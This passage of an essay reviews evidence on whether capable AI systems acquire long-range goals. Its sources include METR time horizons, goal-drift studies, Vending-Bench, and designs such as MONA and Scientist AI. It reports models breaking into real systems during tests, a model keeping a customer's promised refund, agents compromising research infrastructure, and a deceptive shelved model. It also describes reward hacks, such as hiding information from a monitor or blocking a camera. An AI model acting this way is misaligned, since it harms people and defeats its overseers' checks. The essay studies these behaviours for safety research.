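| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | |

The intervals are wide because METR was running out of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its earlier collection took people 16 hours or more. METR added longer tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but the human times for these are mostly estimates. Faisal reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

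Two reanalyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more than they support the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent gains have come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

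METR's results also suggest that most of GPT-5's failures depended on what the task required. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had been losing track of its goal at random, most tasks would have had a mix of successes and failures.

There is more direct evidence that models that handle obstacles well also do well on long tasks. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed short, simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on the software problems in SWE-bench. Soares's first claim predicts this. But a generally better-trained model would probably do better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that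 adaptability makes long tasks possible.

### Tasks at work

METR's earlier tasks have clear instructions and a computer can check the answers. Ordinary work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

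| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, agents were a little over half as likely to complete a task in the longer group as one in the shorter group. By October, they were about three quarters as likely. One would expect this change if agents were getting better at returning to a goal after setbacks, but the researchers may also have learned which long tasks to hand over. The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

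People often helped return agents to their goals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's figures for the first half of the year, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group needed at least one human intervention. When a researcher has to direct an agent back to its goal, the persistence is partly the researcher's. This is the manager-employee arrangement that Christiano's side described.

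*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that agents are much weaker at real work than METR's chart suggests. Naam calculates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies. Faisal gives these lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from missing context and vague instructions, which would also trouble a new employee. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone who knows the project.

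Judgement seems to be a separate difficulty. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use, and none of the designs was good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts. They may have made too little effort, like the block-building models that measured too little, or they may have failed to see that their first attempts were poor.

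### Keeping to a goal over many steps

Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given, measure persistence more directly. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues had agents run simulated share trading, gave them a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version, but every model drifted to some extent. The models drifted more as they became more inclined to repeat patterns from earlier in the task, so an agent might keep buying the same kind of share out of something like habit, without having adopted that as a goal.

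Achyutha Menon and colleagues ran a similar simulation in 2026 with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals even under deliberate pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal. Many of them drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

This suggests that more capable agents pursue a goal for longer. But it fits Christiano's view better than Soares's, because an agent with settled goals of its own shouldn't adopt a stranger's goals halfway through a task. For most of these models, the goal seems to have depended on the text in their context.

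Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, tested models on running a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run lost money. Models forgot orders or believed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and some never recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up.

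That agent still cared about money, since it was protesting a $2 charge. It had formed a false belief about its situation and acted on it with great energy. Someone looking only at the bank balance would have mistaken this for weak goal-directedness.

Later models broke down less. In a second version of the test, which lasted a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 and Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, with about $8,000. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so it was pursuing an assigned goal too far. Newer models have since replaced both. As the agents in these tests became more able, their typical failure changed from losing track of the task to disregarding other people.

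### Break-ins and a shelved model

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It called the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the company intends, and found no attempt by the models to conceal it.

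Most of this looks like models pursuing an assigned goal too far. The tests supplied the target, and the models had no apparent use for the systems they entered beyond completing the exercise. The models resemble the computer agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested, which tried more powerful commands when the ordinary menus didn't work.

Still, nobody told the models to ignore the evidence. If training mostly rewards finished tasks, a model may learn to favour whatever belief lets it continue, and it will bring that tendency to every job. This is close to the desire Christiano expected, for reward or something that usually accompanies it, and a new instruction might not remove it. To support Soares's second claim, though, the models would have to steer towards the same unassigned outcome during quite different tasks, for example by breaking into systems when asked for a poem.

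Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

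Trouble staying within a task again suggests that an agent pursues its goal too strongly rather than too weakly. The deception is more ambiguous, because an agent might lie to make a failed job look finished, which would serve the assigned goal or the reward for it, or to protect a goal of its own. It would help to test whether the lies stop when the agent has nothing to gain on its current task.

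None of these incidents has a control group, so they can't show how common the behaviour is or what causes it. Four break-ins would imply a much higher rate if a hundred tests had the same faulty connection than if a hundred thousand did. Companies also investigate agents that cause damage much more closely than agents that quietly stop, so too much persistence is easier to notice than too little. No one can tell from an incident whether an older, less skilled model would have tried the same thing and failed. And an agent with a goal of its own would leave no sign of it in the record if good behaviour happened to serve that goal.

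### Conversations that end in silence

Evidence on the other side comes from conversations without an assigned task. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes conversations in which researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them little more than permission to do as they liked. In at least nine conversations out of ten, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote about cosmic unity, and by about the thirtieth turn many were exchanging symbols or blank messages.

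A reader of the Buddhist discourses might see this as a capable mind that wants very little when left alone. If that description were right, it would be evidence that ability reduces how many things a mind wants or how strongly it pursues them.

But the same model behaves differently when it has a task. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 often kept going when a sensible assistant would have stopped or asked. Its silence in conversation therefore shows at most what it does when it has no assignment and only a copy of itself to talk to, not a general reluctance to pursue goals.

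Feedback could explain much of the drift. The writer Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that a slight bias in the model builds up as each copy responds to the other. Suppose every message is 10% warmer than the one it answers. After 30 messages, the warmth has grown about 17-fold (1.1³⁰), although each copy was aiming only for a friendly reply. A person would normally interrupt this by changing the subject, but a copy with the same bias adds to it.

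An even simpler explanation for the blank messages may be that the copies ran out of things to say but had to keep replying. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they tended to stop before they began sending blank messages.

It is harder to dismiss the finding that, in about 13% of longer tests in which Anthropic had given the model a specific task or role, the conversation reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns. Wanting something in the behaviourist sense requires both reaching one outcome from many starting points and overcoming obstacles. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley meets only the first condition, because it ends up in the same lake but a dam can stop it.

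It is unclear how far later models share this tendency. The models that Wang and colleagues tested still wrote mostly contemplative pieces, but the more capable models did more in their free-time sessions than the less capable ones. Each session involved a single model with tools, so two models talking only to each other might still drift towards silence.

An experimenter could test whether feedback or wanting explains the drift by replacing one of the two copies with a partner that kept returning to another topic, such as the price of tomatoes. If the drift depends on feedback, the other copy should settle into a conversation about tomatoes. If the model wants that state in the behaviourist sense, it should keep finding ways to bring the conversation back to gratitude.

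## Design studies: capable systems without long-range goals

Nearly all the evidence from AI so far comes from models that developers trained to be assistants or agents. Some researchers have instead tried to design highly capable systems without long-range goals. A single working example would show that intelligence doesn't require such goals. These designs are relevant mainly to how many instrumental goals a system has and how long it keeps any goal, and hardly at all to consistency.

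### Many services in place of one agent

Writers on superintelligence usually pictured a single mind maximising a utility function. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pointed out that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services rather than a single mind. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

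A town that needs a bridge could divide the work among several services. One surveys the river, another compares designs, a third looks for weaknesses in the chosen design and a fourth orders the steel. Each stops when it has delivered its result, and none needs a goal about whether the bridge is still standing in fifty years. The town could still get as good a bridge as a superintelligent engineer would build.

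Somebody still has to decide which service to call next. If the town council decides, the long-range goal belongs to the council. If the council hands those decisions to another service and lets it run for years, the council has built an agent out of services.

### The case for agents

The essayist Gwern replied to proposals like these in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only informs people, who approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will be more efficient and economically valuable than tools, and more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn.

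Choosing which tests to run can make learning much faster. Suppose an oven has 1,023 settings and a baker wants the lowest one that browns a loaf. If she tests the middle setting and keeps halving the remaining range, she needs 10 loaves. If she can only watch while someone else tests the settings in random order, she needs to see about 680 loaves on average, because she has to see both the lowest setting that browns a loaf and the one just below it.

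A system that acts without waiting for approval also saves time. If a job takes 200 steps and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take ten hours.

Neither advantage requires long-range goals. A program that halves the range chooses its own experiments, but it stops after ten loaves and has no use for a second oven. Gwern's argument is therefore better evidence that capable systems will choose actions than that they will have long-range goals.

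A recent result may support the claim about learning. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself, and this model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of working in a computer terminal. But the two models presumably differ in many other ways. A fairer comparison would train two copies of one model, one on experience it chose and the other on experience chosen for it.

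By 2026 the market had largely moved toward agents, as Gwern had predicted. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs, says the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. Agents have been built even for research, which one might expect to suit a tool. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop.

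Drexler's picture still partly fits how AI has developed. The agents in METR's tests and at OpenAI mostly do bounded jobs that people assign and that end after hours or days. But companies tend to use one general model for many kinds of job, so any tendency the model acquires in training can affect all of those jobs.

Commercial success also doesn't show that agents are more intelligent. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that today's models get most of their data about the world in pretraining, when they learn to imitate human writing. They don't choose actions at that stage. Learning to act may increase a model's usefulness more than its knowledge.

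### How myopic training works

Another approach keeps the agent but shortens its view. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a reward, and training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, usually with a discount factor γ:

Ordinary training maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Myopic training maximises r₁

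Suppose an online bookshop's AI assistant can either recommend a good novel or persuade the customer to stop taking advice from anyone else. With invented rewards:

| What the assistant does | Reward today | Reward at the next visit | Total if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a novel | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Persuades the customer to rely on it | 3 | 10 | 12 |

Ordinary training strengthens the persuasion (12 versus 9.5), while myopic training strengthens the recommendation (5 versus 3). The assistant might be able to work out that a dependent customer buys more, but myopic training never rewards it for acting on this.

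Long-range goals could still arise in other ways. Myopic training limits which results earn a reward, but it doesn't stop a model from planning further ahead. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. They also learn from text by people who had long-range goals, and they may imitate those goals. Developers can also reward long-range results by accident, for example if they train ten myopic assistants and keep the one that sold the most books over a year, even though no single reward in training measured yearly sales.

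### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A purely myopic system would be poor at long tasks, because nothing would teach it to prepare for later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to solve this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") by letting an overseer supply the foresight. At each step, training maximises the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model never learns from how its steps actually turn out later.

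The researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They concentrated on hacks that take more than one step, and built three small environments that allow them:

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too easy, then pass them |
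| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text |
| Blocks on a grid | Push one of two blocks into a hole that a camera is watching | Block the camera's view, then push in both |

In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the hack and MONA didn't.

In the programming environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program to pass them. An AI judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much they covered, and the model earned a second reward for passing them. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 0.9, but the model's program earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on easy ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.5 and 1.9 and favours the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.9, which is the same for both, so the model has no reason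 to make the tests easy. The models trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but their programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back.

In the loan environment, the correct decision in the artificial data always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. Another AI model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application, but the ordinary model still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

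The model did learn to pass information to its later self, which looks like scheming to get past a monitor, but it may not have done so to avoid the penalty. In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In the blocks environment, the researchers varied how far ahead agents were trained to look. Each block added 1 to the reward and each step reduced it by 0.01. If pushing in one block takes 10 steps and using the hack to get credit for two takes 25, honest play earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.75. An agent trained to look only a few steps ahead gets no benefit from the longer plan. Agents with longer horizons found the hack more often, but they also tended to perform better. When the overseer's estimates were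 unreliable, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without the hack.

MONA is unusually good evidence for the training claim. In the two language environments, both versions started from the same model and received the same rewards. They differed only in the time horizon of their training, and only one learned to prepare for a later reward. But those tasks had only two steps, and the longer task took place on a toy grid. These experiments can't show whether the method would prevent long-range aims in a model that worked for weeks.

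### What MONA costs and where it fails

Models trained with MONA miss strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating each move would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model trained with MONA would hardly ever learn such a move, and they didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. A MONA-trained model can still exceed human performance, because an overseer can recognise good steps without being able to think of them. But the loss in performance grows as the model's judgement moves further beyond the overseer's.

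The method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Because the model earns approval, it has an incentive to mislead whoever gives it, and lacks only the incentive to accept less approval now in order to get more later.

Approval also must not depend on the actual outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by having a frozen model decide on it. The model in training soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its text, so the hack returned even though the training was still myopic.

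One way to reduce the loss in performance is to give the overseer a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a forecaster might correctly predict that a hack will earn a high reward without mentioning that it is a hack, and the overseer would then approve it. MONA would work best with a forecaster that is highly capable, has no stake in the result and explains its predictions.

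### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed almost exactly this kind of system. Their Scientist AI has a world model that produces explanations of observations and an inference engine that uses those explanations to answer questions. Yoshua Bengio later founded LawZero to build it. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do in the world), and aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

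*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact design, centered on a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

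Two features should keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is that its designers separate facts from claims in the data before training. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* gives the example of changing "Newton has an apple" to "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". If the data includes a novel in which a robot begs not to be switched off, the Predictor learns that somebody wrote those words. It is trained to explain the words rather than to produce more like them.

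The other is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the probability that a shaky bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, savers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10%. If it publishes 98%, they panic and the bank fails with probability 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected squared errors differ:

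10% forecast: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

98% forecast: 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02

A forecaster trained to minimise the errors in its published forecasts would learn to issue forecasts that ruin banks, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so it would get no more reward for a forecast that ruins a bank than for one that doesn't. Separate code, which people can inspect, chooses between the two forecasts and can pick the safer one.

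Bengio and colleagues also show mathematically how a strict form of this requirement prevents some kinds of steering. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published predictions, in a world that is symmetrical around zero. The Predictor must treat mirror-image situations as mirror images, so if it pushes the number up at 2, it must push it down at −2. To steer the number to 5, it would have to push up at both, which the requirement forbids. It could still steer the number to zero by pushing down at 2 and up at −2. Bengio and colleagues note this exception but haven't analysed how many goals similar symmetries would rule out in the real world.

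### How strong is the safety proof?

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm too far even with a safety check on its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Untrained Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

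To illustrate why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Suppose it would have to misjudge 10,000 messages, 100 to each of 100 users, to cause the harm, and that 1% of Predictors would make each mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The illustration relies on independence, although the theorem doesn't assume it. A Predictor that wrongly considered flattery harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, although researchers could disprove a low value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors. The flattery example also shows that a Predictor could be dangerous without having goals, so consequence-invariance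 matters more than the theorem for deciding whether intelligence requires goals.

Another difficulty is that developers can reward true answers but can't see what a system believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports the system's own best guess. It argues that a system rewarded for true answers in training may still be dishonest in new situations. Scientist AI partly addresses this by making the Explainer state its reasons in ordinary language and penalising reasons that don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check might miss beliefs the system can't put into words.

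The results from 2026 are theoretical, and experiments on the main assumptions are still to come. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI therefore provides a detailed argument that a highly capable system without long-range goals is possible, but the project has not yet produced one.

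### Does good prediction need goal-directed search?

Answering a hard question can take a long search. A system working out whether a conjecture is true may have to try many lines of proof, abandon most of them and return to the promising ones. This search is goal-directed in the behaviourist sense, but its goal is to answer one question, and it ends when the system finds the answer.

If the search can include actions in the world, the system would have an instrumental reason to acquire more computers and better data, because these would improve its answers to most hard questions. Bengio and colleagues would allow the system to use a tool, such as a database or a simulation, only to reduce its error on the current question. They would also judge any component that chooses tools by whether it improves predictions, not by its effects on the world.

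That rule is harder to apply to a clinical trial than to a database. Testing whether a drug prevents strokes means recruiting patients, keeping them in the trial for years and dealing with whatever goes wrong. A system that ran the trial only to improve its prediction would still be pursuing a long-range goal. In Bengio and colleagues' design, people or inspectable code would run the trial, and the Predictor would only forecast the results of each possible trial. Prediction from existing evidence therefore seems possible without long-range goals, but gathering new evidence often needs them somewhere in the larger system. Gwern's objection then becomes one about speed, since a system that has to wait for people will often learn more slowly.

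### Asking a predictor what to do next

Someone can also turn a predictor into an agent with a short program. Suppose Oskar wants to become mayor. His program lists actions he could take, uses the predictor to estimate his chance of winning after each one, carries out the one with the highest estimate, and then starts again.

| Oskar's next step | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Hold a debate | 30% |
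| Visit every house in town | 40% |
| Spread a false rumour about his rival | 55% |

The program spreads the rumour. If the rival disproves it, the program queries the predictor again and finds another way. Because it keeps steering towards the same outcome, the program and predictor together want Oskar to win, in the behaviourist sense of "want". The predictor alone doesn't, because if Oskar changed the program to choose the lowest-scoring action, the same predictions would help him lose.

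Oskar's program works much as Paul Christiano suggested. A better predictor would make the program far more effective and let it discover more instrumental goals, even though the predictor itself would gain none.

Scientist AI's safety check would stop some of these programs. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the system also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so it withholds it. The check would protect Oskar's rival only if the designers had included that kind of damage among the harms to avoid. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from building the Predictor into an agent.

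*Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool might itself recommend being made into an agent. If asked for the best way to use its owner's resources, the tool would have to consider that it is one of the most powerful of them, and the best plan might be to let it act. The title overstates this conclusion, since a tool can rate such a plan highly without wanting anyone to adopt it. But an owner who wants results has good reason to follow the advice.

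### Ability, training or demand

These designs suggest that long-range goals come most directly from training. The MONA experiments are the best evidence for this. Bengio also attributes current agents' goal-seeking to their training, which uses imitation of human writing and reinforcement learning, and he thinks a different kind of training could avoid it.

Ability still affects how well a system pursues its trained goals. Bengio writes that a larger model, trained for longer, is better at searching for actions that achieve its goals. It remains unproven that ability has no effect of its own. If researchers trained larger and larger Predictors without rewarding consequences, and the larger ones began to skew their answers to bring about some outcome, that would be evidence that greater ability itself causes goal-directedness.

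*Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more like agents because users want it. It also argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone asks for that. The results from the blocks environment partly support this, since looking further ahead made the agents better at the task and more likely to cheat. A developer who wants the best performance will therefore often choose training that encourages long-range aims.

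Demand can favour disinterested systems too. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) writes that LawZero's first product is likely to be a monitor that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI. He cites a forecast that worldwide sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will grow by nearly 500%, to $21 billion, by 2035. But much of the need for such a monitor comes from customers already using agents.
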